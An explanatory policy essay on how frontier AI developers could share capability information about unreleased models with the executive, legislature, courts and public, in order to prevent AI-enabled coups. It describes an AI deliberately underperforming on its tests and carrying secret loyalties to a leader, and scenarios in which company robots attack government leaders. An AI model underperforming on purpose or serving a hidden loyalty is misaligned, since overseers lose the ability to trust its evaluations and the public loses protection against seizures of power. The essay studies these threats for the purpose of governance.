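# Sharing frontier AI capability information with legislatures, courts and the public

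## Who knows what an unreleased AI system can do

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Before a developer sells a new model or decides to keep it, its staff test the model and usually use it inside the company. During that time, the developer has capability information (test results, expert trials, measurements of the model's effect on the company's own research) that legislators, judges, most officials and the public do not have. In 2025 several authors proposed that developers share this information with more than one branch of government and with the public, chiefly to stop a president or a chief executive from using a secret AI advantage to seize power. Any such scheme must take into account how developers get the information and how long only they have it.

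### Internal deployment

The gap exists because companies use models before they release them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) consider this too narrow, because it leaves out models that a company sells and also uses internally for sensitive work. They count any model that performs "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core infrastructure. Their definition suits a safety auditor, who wants to know what a model can access. The narrower definition, which covers only models a company uses before releasing them or without ever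 releasing them, is more useful for asking who knows what a model can do, because anyone with an account can start testing a model once it is on sale.

Commercial advantage is one reason to keep a model internal. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour in these companies, so a model that does some of their work helps the leading company pull further ahead. Stix and colleagues expected developers to cut back on outside release as a result. In September 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, posted that the model Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available, and credited it with bringing some product plans forward by six months (quoted by the newsletter writer Liberty, 2026, in *Living One Model Ahead*). Because the post is a boast on social media, it is weak evidence of the size of the effect,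 though decent evidence of the incentive.

Keeping a model internal out of caution would also make it harder for outsiders to know about. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that more than two dozen sources described debates inside the two companies over whether to stop releasing new frontier models and reserve them for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

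### How developers measure capabilities

The first signs of what a model can do come during pretraining, the initial stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts, and developers can use loss to forecast how strong the model will be when pretraining ends. A few people inside a company can therefore have a rough idea of a model's strength before there is a finished model to test. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that labs rarely share such data. OpenAI published its loss trend in November 2026, and Anthropic followed on December 4.

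Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers, such as software bugs to repair or science questions, that let a developer compare models cheaply. The score depends a good deal on how the test is set up. For its chemical and biological tests of the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the model tools, refined the prompts after failures, tried several versions from different points in training, and included a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. It reported the highest score, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards.) An outsider who runs the same benchmark on a commercial version may well get a lower score, because that version will refuse some of the questions.

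Some dangerous abilities can't be measured with a fixed test, so developers use people to assess them. In expert red teaming, specialists probe a model for harmful help and compare it with human sources of varying quality. In an uplift trial, researchers measure how much better people perform a task with the model than without it. Anthropic used the tools available in 2023 as its baseline. In one trial, it asked biology PhD graduates to construct catastrophic scenarios. Every participant's plan had critical shortcomings, while experts could consistently build largely feasible plans. Anthropic concluded that the model enhanced existing expertise more than it replaced it. Because such trials take longer than benchmarks, the company ran them on an earlier version of the model and used automated scores to argue that the later version was comparable.

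The hardest thing to measure is how much AI speeds up AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides the problem into inputs, the research process and outputs. Inputs include how much staff use AI agents, what the agents cost relative to human labour, and where researchers spend their time. The research process covers measures of research activity and researchers' own views on using AI, and outputs include code changed and experiments run. According to Liberty, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. Nobody outside the company can produce a figure like that, because it comes from the company's own logs.

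Direct tests of research ability are becoming less informative. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of the model Opus 4.6. The model had reached the ceiling of most of the autonomy tests, so Anthropic based its conclusion primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported from METR's tests of public models that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. This matters for disclosure because an outsider with access to the model can rerun a benchmark but cannot reproduce a survey of the developer's staff.

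### One result, from first test to system card

Without human help, Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. How the public learned of this ability is unusually well documented.

Early signs in training suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities. Anthropic was worried enough to arrange, for the first time, a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. At that point, the people who knew about these signs were those training and reviewing the model. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic opened an early version to internal use, and a much larger part of the company could see firsthand what the model could do. Anthropic's testing then showed the jump in hacking ability. In the company's ordinary risk assessments, subject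 experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final determination.

Before publication, Anthropic gave the model to external testers, "including government organizations", to examine cyber and other risks. It also decided to offer the model to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, on condition that they use it only for cybersecurity. The public learned of the finding on April 7, when the company published the system card and a technical post on the model's cyber abilities. The system card was Anthropic's first for a model it was not making generally available.

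The company used the model internally for six weeks before publication. A legislator with no contacts at the company would have learned of the model on the same day as the public.

Anthropic chose to publish, and that discretion matters more for internal models. The third version of its risk policy, adopted in February 2026, promised regular risk reports on all its public models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that, for internal models, the reports were to cover those that Anthropic itself determined could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, so outsiders would depend on the company's judgment to hear about an internal model.

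### How long the gap lasts

In the AI Futures Project's April 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the forecasting group, guessed that three to nine months typically pass between a frontier capability first existing and its announcement to the public. He offered no data for this guess. The essay had also been in his drafts for a year, so the figure may describe 2024 as much as 2025. He expected the delay to grow because the leaders of a project close to human-level AI would fear public backlash, faster competition and being shut down.

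Two cases from 2026 give a rough idea of the delay. For Mythos Preview it was at least six weeks from the first internal use, and the capability must have emerged somewhat earlier, during training. Anthropic disclosed a second model, known outside the company only as "Model 2", in a risk report that came out on August 14 and covered the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The model was therefore probably at least a month old when the public heard of it. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff already used it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. The company added that it was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered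 improvements.

In other cases the public has learned of a capability from what a model did. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. Mills, who described both in November 2026, also attributes a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face to unreleased models. Her sources said the best internal models at the two companies were far more powerful than anything on sale.

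On this evidence, the delay before an announcement can be shorter than Kokotajlo guessed, while the delay before release can be much longer, or permanent. But the sample is badly skewed because it contains only capabilities that a company announced or that came to light through a feat or an accident. It would not include a capability that a company has kept secret for nine months, so it cannot settle whether his estimate is right. Anthropic itself concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". How much a delay matters depends on how fast the models improve during it.

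### Being told about a capability and having access to it

The public debate often conflates information about a model with access to it, partly because the same proposals ask for both. A senator who reads that a model can break into web browsers has information, while a security firm that can run the model has access.

In his essay, for example, Kokotajlo asks for both information and access. He wants companies, once their models pass certain scores, to post a public leaderboard showing their best internal results on every capability measure of interest. He also wants them to let at least ten thousand outside researchers use, under heavy monitoring, every model still in internal use, which is a far larger concession. Charnock and colleagues' disclosure table covers only information, including benchmark scores and the share of computing that internal models consume. By contrast, the podcaster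 Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, called for public access. He proposed in December that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use that model for at least 90 days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested a waiting period of similar length, and Patel added that companies should have to release the model during it.

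The public can know what a model can do without having access to it. As Acharya and Delaney observed in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, the public knew in the summer of 2025 that OpenAI had a model capable of gold-medal performance at the world's leading mathematics competition, but the company would not release it for months. The same was true of Mythos Preview, with higher stakes. Anthropic could publish a long account of the model's hacking ability because reading about the model did not let anyone use it. Giving everyone access would have given attackers the same tool as defenders.

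Recipients who are given only information have to trust the company that supplies it. Access allows some checking, but an outside tester who can only query a model will not discover how many copies the company is running or what work they do. METR has therefore sought both information and access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records that in the first half of 2026 METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. METR later assessed how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers had to trust METR's account of it.

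For anyone worried about concentrated power, the danger is exclusive access, where only one person or a small group can use a powerful capability. Telling Congress about that access does not end it, but it gives Congress a chance to respond, which helps only if Congress has the time and the means.

### What each branch of government would need

Most leading developers are in the United States, where the constitution divides power among three branches. The executive (the president and the federal agencies) carries out the law, commands the armed forces and runs the intelligence services. It needs technical detail early because if a model can break a widely used operating system, somebody has to patch government computers before others find the same flaw. Congress, the legislature, writes statutes, approves spending and oversees the executive. It needs less engineering detail and more regular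 comparison, such as how far the best internal models are ahead of the public ones, who can use them, and whether the executive is among the users. The courts can only decide disputes that others bring to them. A judge needs evidence on a particular question, such as whether a system could have done what a plaintiff alleges, in a form that both sides can challenge. The case may arrive years after the event, so preserving the original records matters more to a court than receiving them quickly.

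Information about unreleased AI systems now goes mostly to the executive branch. Charnock and colleagues mention that Anthropic and OpenAI let government testers in the United States and Britain examine non-public versions of their safety filters. The American testers work for CAISI, a unit of the Commerce Department, and the British ones for the AI Security Institute, which is part of a ministry. Kokotajlo expects secrecy to favour the executive branch, and cites the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, as a precedent. Its leaders worked to hide the project from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, but the Soviet Union still found out about it.

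In parliamentary systems such as Britain's and Canada's, the prime minister governs with the support of a majority in the lower house and can lose office without it. This gives legislators a stronger formal remedy than Congress has, but the governing party's members are reluctant to use it against their own leader, and ministers largely control what parliament hears. Sending capability information to the legislature would therefore do little unless it also reached opposition members and the committees they sit on.

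## The 2025 proposals and how disclosure is meant to prevent a power grab

In April 2025 three publications argued that companies should not keep secret what their most advanced AI systems can do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, deals most directly with seizures of power. Published by Forethought, an AI strategy research institute, it uses the term "AI-enabled coup" for a small group, or even one person, using advanced AI to take control of a state illegitimately. Daniel Kokotajlo's essay for the AI Futures Project and the Apollo Research report by Stix and colleagues treat a seizure of power as one of two dangers, along with people losing control of the AI itself.

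The agreement among all three is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kokotajlo commented on both of the other texts before publication, and Stix and colleagues take much of their account of how an AI-enabled coup would work from Davidson and his co-authors. The three disagree, though, about who should receive the information, and much of the case for disclosure depends on who does.

### How exclusive access could lead to a coup

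Coups have always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep working, and any of them may refuse or tell someone about the plan. Military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Forethought describes three ways in which AI could remove this protection. Leaders could replace staff and soldiers with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could build AI that passes its tests but is secretly loyal to a particular person or group and later acts for them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than the best human experts at hacking, weapons design, persuasion or political strategy. Telling outsiders what AI systems can do is mainly relevant to the third of these, exclusive access.

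Davidson and his co-authors expect that fewer companies will be able to afford the most advanced models. The first company to automate AI research may pull far ahead of the rest, or a government may merge them all into one project. They also expect access to narrow inside the leading company. In 2025 many employees could use versions of a model with few safeguards. As models become more dangerous, a company has good reason to restrict them, but its chief executive can demand an exemption by citing productivity, and a president can do so by citing national security. Once AI systems do the research, the company may no longer employ many of the people who now need the best model for their work.

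A group with this kind of access could hack into the armed forces' autonomous weapons, if the armed forces rely on them, or design and build its own weapons. It could also work through ordinary politics. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, Davidson describes how elected leaders dismantle the limits on their own power, usually through a long struggle with courts, legislators and other opponents. In Venezuela, opponents briefly held the head of state prisoner before he regained power. A leader who has much better AI than his opponents, and can stop them from getting anything similar, would have a large advantage in such a struggle.

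When the host asked how likely an AI-enabled coup in the United States is, Davidson said about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He assumed that a plot needs a couple of steps that are each less likely than not, such as a chief executive deciding to do something egregious and the technical plan then working. Two steps at 40% each would give 16%, and he wondered whether to add the company and government routes together, which would raise the figure. The estimate is a guess, and there is no past AI-enabled coup to check it against. Even if the true probability were a tenth of his estimate, precautions that take little effort would still be worthwhile.

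### Who would receive the information

Ideally, Forethought would have developers publish everything relevant to coup risk, from test results to the rules that their systems follow. Where publication would endanger national security, help criminals or give away trade secrets, developers should still inform several groups of trusted people:

- a significant number of the company's own employees
- officials in the executive
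- members of the legislature, including several people from all the major parties
- expert bodies, such as government AI safety institutes and independent auditors

The authors would add academics, allied countries, civil society groups and journalists where possible.

The list does not include courts. Davidson and his co-authors would give courts a part in overseeing a single centralised AI project if a government set one up, and they separately suggest that a court might veto unlawful orders to autonomous weapons. Neither role would give judges regular information about a private company's models.

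The list includes employees because if a company divides its work into isolated teams, or hands it to AI, most of its staff may not know what its newest model does. Employees are also hard to silence in large numbers. On AXRP, Davidson said that if a company asked all its staff to keep quiet about a coup, the request would backfire. This check weakens as the company employs fewer people.

In his AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo proposes informing the public at large, so Congress and the courts would learn what everyone else learns. Besides the leaderboard and researcher access described earlier, he wants each company to publish a "safety case", a document explaining why it thinks its AI does not endanger people, and to let employees criticise the document publicly without asking permission. He would keep terrorists from getting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

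Kokotajlo's larger worry is that, without openness, only a few dozen people would judge whether a superhuman AI system is trustworthy. He thinks openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. He also expects it to make a seizure of power less likely, because the rest of society would know more about what was happening. He used to think the best protection was for well-meaning people to build the technology first, but he now thinks even they would be tempted to abuse it.

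Stix and colleagues would share detailed information with far fewer people: the staff who have permission to use the internal system and, where national security is at stake, a selected government agency. In high-stakes cases, the agency could also veto some of the company's decisions. They would give the public minimal or high-level information, such as whether the company has a board overseeing internal use, partly because they fear that disclosing more would intensify the race between developers. They suggest that companies could receive benefits such as better physical security or access to energy in return for openness towards government.

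| Proposal | Who would receive capability information | Main reasons | Promises or law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | The public where safe; otherwise many employees, executive officials, legislators from all major parties and expert bodies | To stop a coup by a company leader, head of state or military official | Developers should act, and governments should require it through procurement, regulation and legislation |
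| AI Futures Project | The public, with access to internal models for outside researchers | To avoid losing control of AI and to prevent concentrated power | Company promises, together with regulation or executive orders |
| Stix and colleagues | Staff cleared to use the system and selected government agencies; an outline for the public | To avoid losing control of AI and to detect a build-up of power inside a company | Recommendations to companies, though the conclusion speaks of "mandating" transparency |

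The narrow list makes more sense given Stix and colleagues' main example, in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers use an unreleased model to accumulate power. A government agency is a natural body to warn about such a plot, but it would be a poor choice if the president were involved, because the agency answers to the president. Forethought's researchers worry about heads of state as much as about chief executives, so they want legislators from every major party to know.

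### How disclosure would interrupt a plot

Disclosure is meant to prevent a small group from using exclusive access to a powerful capability to seize power. If outsiders do not know about the capability, nobody opposes the group while it prepares. With disclosure, they would know and could interfere with the preparations.

Without a disclosure rule, outsiders could well remain unaware of a company's progress. A company that was racing ahead by building data centres would be easy to spot. But Stix and colleagues point out that if the progress came almost entirely from better software, there would be no construction or unusual purchases to notice. Forethought adds that if a model were secretly loyal to a chief executive, he could tell it to do badly on its tests, so that even the official results would understate its capabilities.

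Preparation for a coup could also become harder to see. At present, raising a private army takes many people and a long time, and the state would notice. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own research, replaces its employees and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the robots to make small drones, which attack military and government leaders. Outsiders would have seen the industrial base, which is too large to hide for long, but they might not have known how quickly the company's AI could turn ordinary factories into arms factories. If they had known, they could have inspected the factories or limited the company's growth while it was still weak.

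Davidson's account of how coups succeed suggests another reason to inform people openly. On AXRP he draws on *Seizing Power* by Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side and to avoid killing one another. Plotters therefore try to make everyone believe that everyone else has accepted the coup. They capture a radio station and announce victory, or gather the generals, declare that everyone there has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A tenth of the army can win this way even if most of the rest oppose the coup, because the opponents don't know how many others oppose it too.

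If this is right, it helps when people know about a dangerous capability and also know that others know. A public report achieves that, while private briefings may not. But publicity could also help the plotters. A group that already has overwhelming weapons may want everyone to hear about them, because soldiers who believe resistance is hopeless will not resist. Disclosure therefore helps the opposition most when it comes before the group can use the capability to threaten people.

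For disclosure to work, then, the information has to arrive in time, and the recipients have to understand it, be able to act on it, and be independent of the group that has the capability.

Stix and colleagues illustrate how short the time might be with a calculation based on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power is needed to train a model to a given standard. They assume that efficiency normally triples each year, so after *t* years it is 3^*t* times its starting level. If a company's internal AI raised this to a ninefold gain each year, the company would make a normal year's progress when 9^*t* = 3, which gives *t* = 0.5, or six months. Officials who received a report six months late would then be a full year behind at the old pace. The numbers are only illustrative, and faster AI research could keep speeding up. But annual reports would be too slow for progress at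 this rate, which is why Stix and colleagues want companies to hand over a system card before they start using a model internally.

Officials may not understand the information they receive. A senator who reads a list of benchmark scores, for example, may not know whether the model could defeat the army's computer security. Forethought wants both the executive and the legislature to hire more technical staff, and wants independent auditors to check the information so that officials without technical training can rely on it. Both are harder if one project is far ahead of the others, because the only people able to judge its systems may work there.

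A recipient who understands the danger may still have no power over the company. A recipient's independence also depends on who is plotting the power grab. The head of a government agency may be able to check a chief executive but not the president who appointed him. An employee may be well placed to notice a colleague's misuse but find it hard to report the boss. No single recipient is independent of every possible plotter, so a list that includes several kinds of recipients has a clear advantage over a short one.

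### Why telling only the president could make things worse

Kokotajlo predicts that a company close to human-level AI would bring in the White House, and argues in his AI Futures Project essay that this could protect a bad project. He imagines project leaders who are working against everyone else's interests. If they don't tell the president about the project, an employee may, and the president may be alarmed enough to shut it down. So the leaders go to the president first and explain that the technology is extremely dangerous, that China must not get it, and that they need help with security. The president now shares the secret, and when an employee comes forward with a warning, the president's first thought is that the employee is a traitor.

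A sympathetic White House can improve the project's security, make whistleblowing harder and discredit anyone who tries it. Kokotajlo doubts that any other part of the government could shut the project down without the president's approval. The president would lack the expertise to judge whether the AI is safe, and would hesitate to consult many outside experts because they might leak.

Kokotajlo is conjecturing about how a president would react, and he offers no past example. A president might just as well see an enormously powerful company as a rival. The executive also commands the army and the federal police, so it is the most useful branch to warn if a company's chief executive is plotting alone. The scheme that Stix and colleagues propose could work well in that case.

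Kokotajlo's argument is stronger where the president has something to gain from the project. Even a president who is not planning a coup will be reluctant to hear that the project is dangerous if he has come to regard secrecy as vital to national security, or has approved decisions that would look reckless in public. The plotters will then have neutralised the official best able to stop them, so informing only one branch of government can leave the public less safe than informing none.

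The obvious remedy is to inform the legislature, and as far as possible the public, at the same time as the executive. A president can easily portray an employee as a traitor for revealing a secret project to Congress, but this is much harder when opposition members already know roughly what the system can do and the employee is reporting its misuse.

### Whether a leader could cancel the disclosures

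Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but argues that some would be hard for a leader to remove alone. A president or chief executive determined to seize power could presumably stop sending reports to people who might object. But if a company stops informing legislators, auditors and its own employees, they all lose information, and together they may be strong enough to resist. A leader would also find it harder to justify dropping a safeguard that already works smoothly and imposes little burden.

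The authors also think that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would not spend years planning a coup but might attempt one if they had an easy chance. They give the example of a leader who has no thought of a coup until he consults a superintelligent model without safeguards. He learns from its output that seizing power is the best way to achieve his aims, and he gets a plan for doing so. Restrictions that keep him away from that model may prevent the attempt, even though he could have removed them with enough effort.

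Davidson faced a stronger version of the objection in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that companies whose leaders were considering a power grab would undermine their controls from the outset, so only harmless companies would have real ones. They were discussing the monitoring of employees' use of AI, but the same worry applies to disclosure. Davidson answered that the most realistic danger is a leader who takes whatever step seems useful next, without a plan to seize power. At an early stage, that leader has little reason to oppose a sensible rule, even one that covers senior staff. Companies can then formalise their commitments, which can eventually become law. Wiblin added that the controls should ideally be working while thousands of people are still involved, well before AI does nearly all the work and perhaps five humans are left.

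These replies make a good case for starting early, but a weaker one that the disclosures would survive. Nobody knows how many potential plotters are opportunists, and Forethought offers no evidence for its hope that safeguards could prevent most attempts. Their survival also depends heavily on the legal form. Kokotajlo would accept executive orders as a basis for public reporting, but a president can revoke an executive order alone. A statute is safer because the president needs Congress to repeal it, though he may still enforce it badly.

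The main defense of disclosure that can be withdrawn is that people can notice when it stops. If a company has published its best internal results every month for two years and then stops, legislators and journalists will ask why. This works only if the reports are regular and many people expect them. If the company briefs two officials in secret whenever it thinks there is something to tell, nobody else will notice when the briefings end. People also won't notice if the company keeps publishing reports but starts to falsify them, which is why the proposals also include auditors and protection for whistleblowers. The objection that disclosure can be withdrawn is therefore strongest against voluntary, private disclosure, and it remains serious wherever a head of state controls the rules.

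### Knowing about a danger without being able to stop it

Even prompt and honest disclosure may reach people who have no power to act on it. Kokotajlo concedes much of this in his AI Futures Project essay, writing that under his own plan the same tiny group would still decide how to handle the risks. The plan would improve the discussion that informs the group's decisions by including a wider range of people.

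Forethought wants to spread decision-making power as well as information. It says companies should have strong independent boards, and their employees should keep some influence even after AI could replace them. Contracts between companies and governments could let either side veto especially dangerous projects, and regulation could require approval before a company develops or deploys certain systems. Forethought also cites the 1943 Quebec Agreement, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb without each other's consent, as a model for sharing decisions between countries.

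Of these measures, the authors find contracts especially promising because they should be relatively easy to arrange. A contract gives the company and the government some protection against each other. It does little for Congress, however, because the executive signs and manages it. If the president and the company agree, neither will use its veto. Legislators would need powers of their own, such as control over essential project funding or a statute that requires their consent.

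The other part of Forethought's answer is to share access to the AI itself. The authors would share different capabilities with different people:

- They would usually make strategic advice widely available. If that proved too dangerous, they would still give access to employees, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments.
- Employees and auditors would have the AI that does AI research, so that nobody could use it to create secret loyalties that others cannot detect.
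- Hacking ability would go first to those who protect critical systems, with several parties watching how they use it.
- Military capabilities would stay restricted, but several government bodies would oversee their development and use.

Forethought is most opposed to letting only one actor use a dangerous capability. Denying it to everyone is safer only if the safeguards are unbreakable, because anyone who broke them would become its sole user. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that he does not mind if some people can use AI that follows any instruction, provided there are many of them and they can check one another. In his view, the danger is that one person alone controls the most powerful systems, running on the most computing power.

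Shared access is a weaker safeguard when computing power is unequal. A legislator and a chief executive might use the same model, but the legislator might have one account while the chief executive could direct a whole data centre to work on his plan. Forethought notes that senior people can influence how a company divides up its computing power. To give legislators a comparable ability to investigate and plan, a government would have to pay for a large share of computing power that the executive could not switch off.

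Having more than one leading company would also help, and Davidson argues on AXRP that two separate companies would provide much of the protection. Each could use its AI to look for secret loyalties in the other's systems, and the army could have one company's AI control a robot while the other's could shut it down. He would prefer several regulated companies to a single national project. But he thinks the existing checks on companies and presidents are so weak that even a single project might be an improvement if its designers took great care to reduce the risk of a coup.

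Disclosure by itself can leave people well informed but powerless to act. Shared decisions and shared access address this problem, but they are much more demanding measures. Davidson gave a modest assessment on AXRP, saying that company transparency, testing, whistleblower protection and strong government AI institutes would together help "a fair bit".

### Whether the news could tempt its recipients

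Information about a powerful capability may also give somebody the idea of using it. A president or general who learns that a company's AI can break into almost any computer may ask for access. Forethought itself expects heads of state and military leaders to demand access on national security grounds. In two of its scenarios, the government takes over frontier AI for security reasons, and a head of state then uses the best systems to defeat the legislature. In both, the head of state knows what the AI can do and controls it, so the problem is not a lack of information in the executive.

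Forethought's argument about opportunists strengthens this objection. If some leaders would seize power only when they see a clear opportunity, a report describing that opportunity could prompt them to act. The authors have to answer that knowing about a capability is much less dangerous than being able to use it. They would have several parties monitor any use of dangerous capabilities, avoid a single government project unless other risks make one necessary, and forbid officials to use government AI for partisan ends. A president could still learn about the hacking model under these rules, but would have to get past other people to run it.

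The temptation is weaker for other recipients, because members of Congress do not command troops and newspaper readers cannot order a company to hand over its model. Still, a party in the legislature that fears a coup by its opponents may decide that the safest course is to put its own allies in charge of the company. This is another reason to share the information with members of all the major parties, since each can watch how the others try to use it.

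The objection still applies to the executive, however. The executive needs early warning of dangerous capabilities to protect the country, but it is also the branch best able to take them for itself. Davidson said on AXRP that companies might be in a weak position to refuse if the executive demanded AI without safeguards. Rules about who may use the systems would therefore have to be in force before a president learns what the systems can do.

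## What developers would disclose, and when

A legislator who knows only that a company has a very strong model can't tell who might misuse it, or how. Forethought therefore asks developers to disclose what their AI systems can do, how people use them, how the developers intend them to behave, what safeguards exist against a coup, and how large the developers think the risk is. This covers models used only inside the company as well as those on sale.

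### The five kinds of information

Capability information comes first because the rest is hard to interpret without it. A recipient could conclude from good test results that some kind of misuse has become possible, for example that one person can now break into systems that previously only a team could. But the results show only how the model performed under test conditions. A model usually does better with more computing power, and whoever directs the company's data centres can give it far more than a tester did.

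Forethought also wants developers to disclose who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much computing power. This information would come closest to revealing a coup plot in progress. If a chief executive's office were running a large unexplained project on a model that nobody else could use, anyone who received this information would have good reason to ask questions. Developers would share the details of high-stakes uses, such as military work and AI research, with trusted outsiders and publish redacted versions. Forethought also wants AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup, though this fails if the plotter can use a version that doesn't send alerts.

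Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all the computing power it uses, in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour), and publish the share that goes to each kind of work. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's computing power normally and 20% during an agreed slowdown. Such shares are a sensible way to check on a slowdown, their intended purpose, but they could miss a coup plot, which might use far less computing power. If a company had a million chips, one person could use a thousand of them for a plot, and that tenth of one per cent would be lost when the shares were rounded. The example log lists a user's name for each job, so at least one independent recipient would need to see the entries as well as the totals.

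A model spec describes how a developer intends its model to behave. A reader could learn from it whether the model should refuse an illegal order from the chief executive, or whether a military system should put the law above the head of state when the two conflict. Under Forethought's proposal, users would always get the spec of the model they use. For military work and AI research, several outside parties would get the full text and the public would get a redacted version.

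A spec records only intentions, and a secret loyalty would not appear in it, so Forethought wants developers to publish how well their models follow their specs. Even a spec written in good faith needs interpreting in cases its writers did not foresee. If the AI tries to infer what the writers meant, they gain power that nobody else can see in the text. If it defers completely to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. Forethought's firmest advice is to test both the spec and the model on a very large number of unusual cases. The results would probably be more useful to a recipient than the spec.

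Information about safeguards would help a recipient work out how many people a plotter would need to involve. Forethought suggests dividing model development between teams, having several people review all the code, and logging any use of a model without guardrails. It also wants developers to record a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that people can detect later tampering. These safeguards don't help much if one executive can waive them, so a recipient should ask who can grant exceptions and how often they have done so, since a written policy may not include this information.

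The last item is the company's own assessment of the risk of a coup. To write it, the company has to combine the other information, for example that a model can hack into servers, that three people can use it without restrictions, and that nobody reviews the logs. Outsiders can then challenge a particular step in the reasoning. The weakness is that the senior managers who approve the assessment are among the people whose conduct it should cover, so it is safer to treat it as a list of assumptions to check than to rely on its conclusion.

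### Which capabilities matter and how to measure them

Forethought singles out capabilities in AI research, military research, cyber, strategy and persuasion. Most of these could replace people a plotter would otherwise have to recruit, or help the plotter defeat those who resist. AI research matters because it can produce all the others, as well as models that have secret loyalties or lack guardrails.

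Developers have several tests of how well models do AI research. RE-Bench compares models with human experts on research engineering problems, and SWE-Bench Pro uses long software tasks, but the best models may be close to the ceiling of both. METR instead estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *METR Time Horizons* describes an update in which the time horizon of recent models doubled about every 3.5 months, compared with seven months in METR's original estimate.

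None of these tests shows how much faster the whole company is progressing. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) asks companies to publish data on how quickly their training methods improve, which would help show this. It warns that the result depends on the size of the training run used to measure it. In an example with invented numbers, a new technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A company could honestly report either figure, so it would have to report the scale too.

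Hacking is easier to test, because an attack on a piece of software either works or doesn't. Testers can give a model real programs and count the flaws it finds and exploits. It is much harder to test whether the model could take over an army's drones while trained staff defend the network. An outside tester can't try this on the real system, and a copy may lack the weakness that would let the model in.

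Researchers can measure persuasion by randomly assigning people to talk to a model or to a human and comparing how much their opinions change. These experiments are good evidence about conversations with ordinary members of the public, but poor evidence about whether a model could persuade a colonel to keep his troops in barracks.

There is no good public test of AI systems' ability to do military research. Forethought wants companies and outside auditors to test for this ability but does not describe a test. A realistic one would require classified knowledge and probably a workshop, since judging a weapon design involves building the weapon. Chemistry and engineering questions cover parts of the work. Forethought also wants oversight of factories to be based on what they could produce, regardless of what their owners intend. This would be easier to check, because an inspector can look at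 the machines.

Strategy is even harder to measure. It includes winning elections, choosing allies and finding a route to power, and Forethought admits that it isn't clear how much better than humans AI could become at these things. Forecasting questions and simulated negotiations each test one component, but nobody can score a plan for defeating a real legislature without trying it. If a disclosure contains nothing about strategy, recipients should assume that nobody has measured it well, not that the model is bad at it.

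### Questions about internal models

Charnock and colleagues turn the general demand for openness into four categories of questions that a company could answer about its internal models.

| Category | What the developer would report | What might go only to regulators or auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to those on sale; scores on a few benchmarks of AI research; internal models' share of the computing power spent on running models; large differences from public models, for example in hacking | Detailed computing figures; for a short time, the relationship to public models |
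| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human steering; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how | Exactly where in the training process the models work, and with how much autonomy |
| Safety measures | Monitoring and other controls; attempts to defeat them; scores on tests of misbehaviour | Designs of particular safeguards and the weaknesses that tests reveal |
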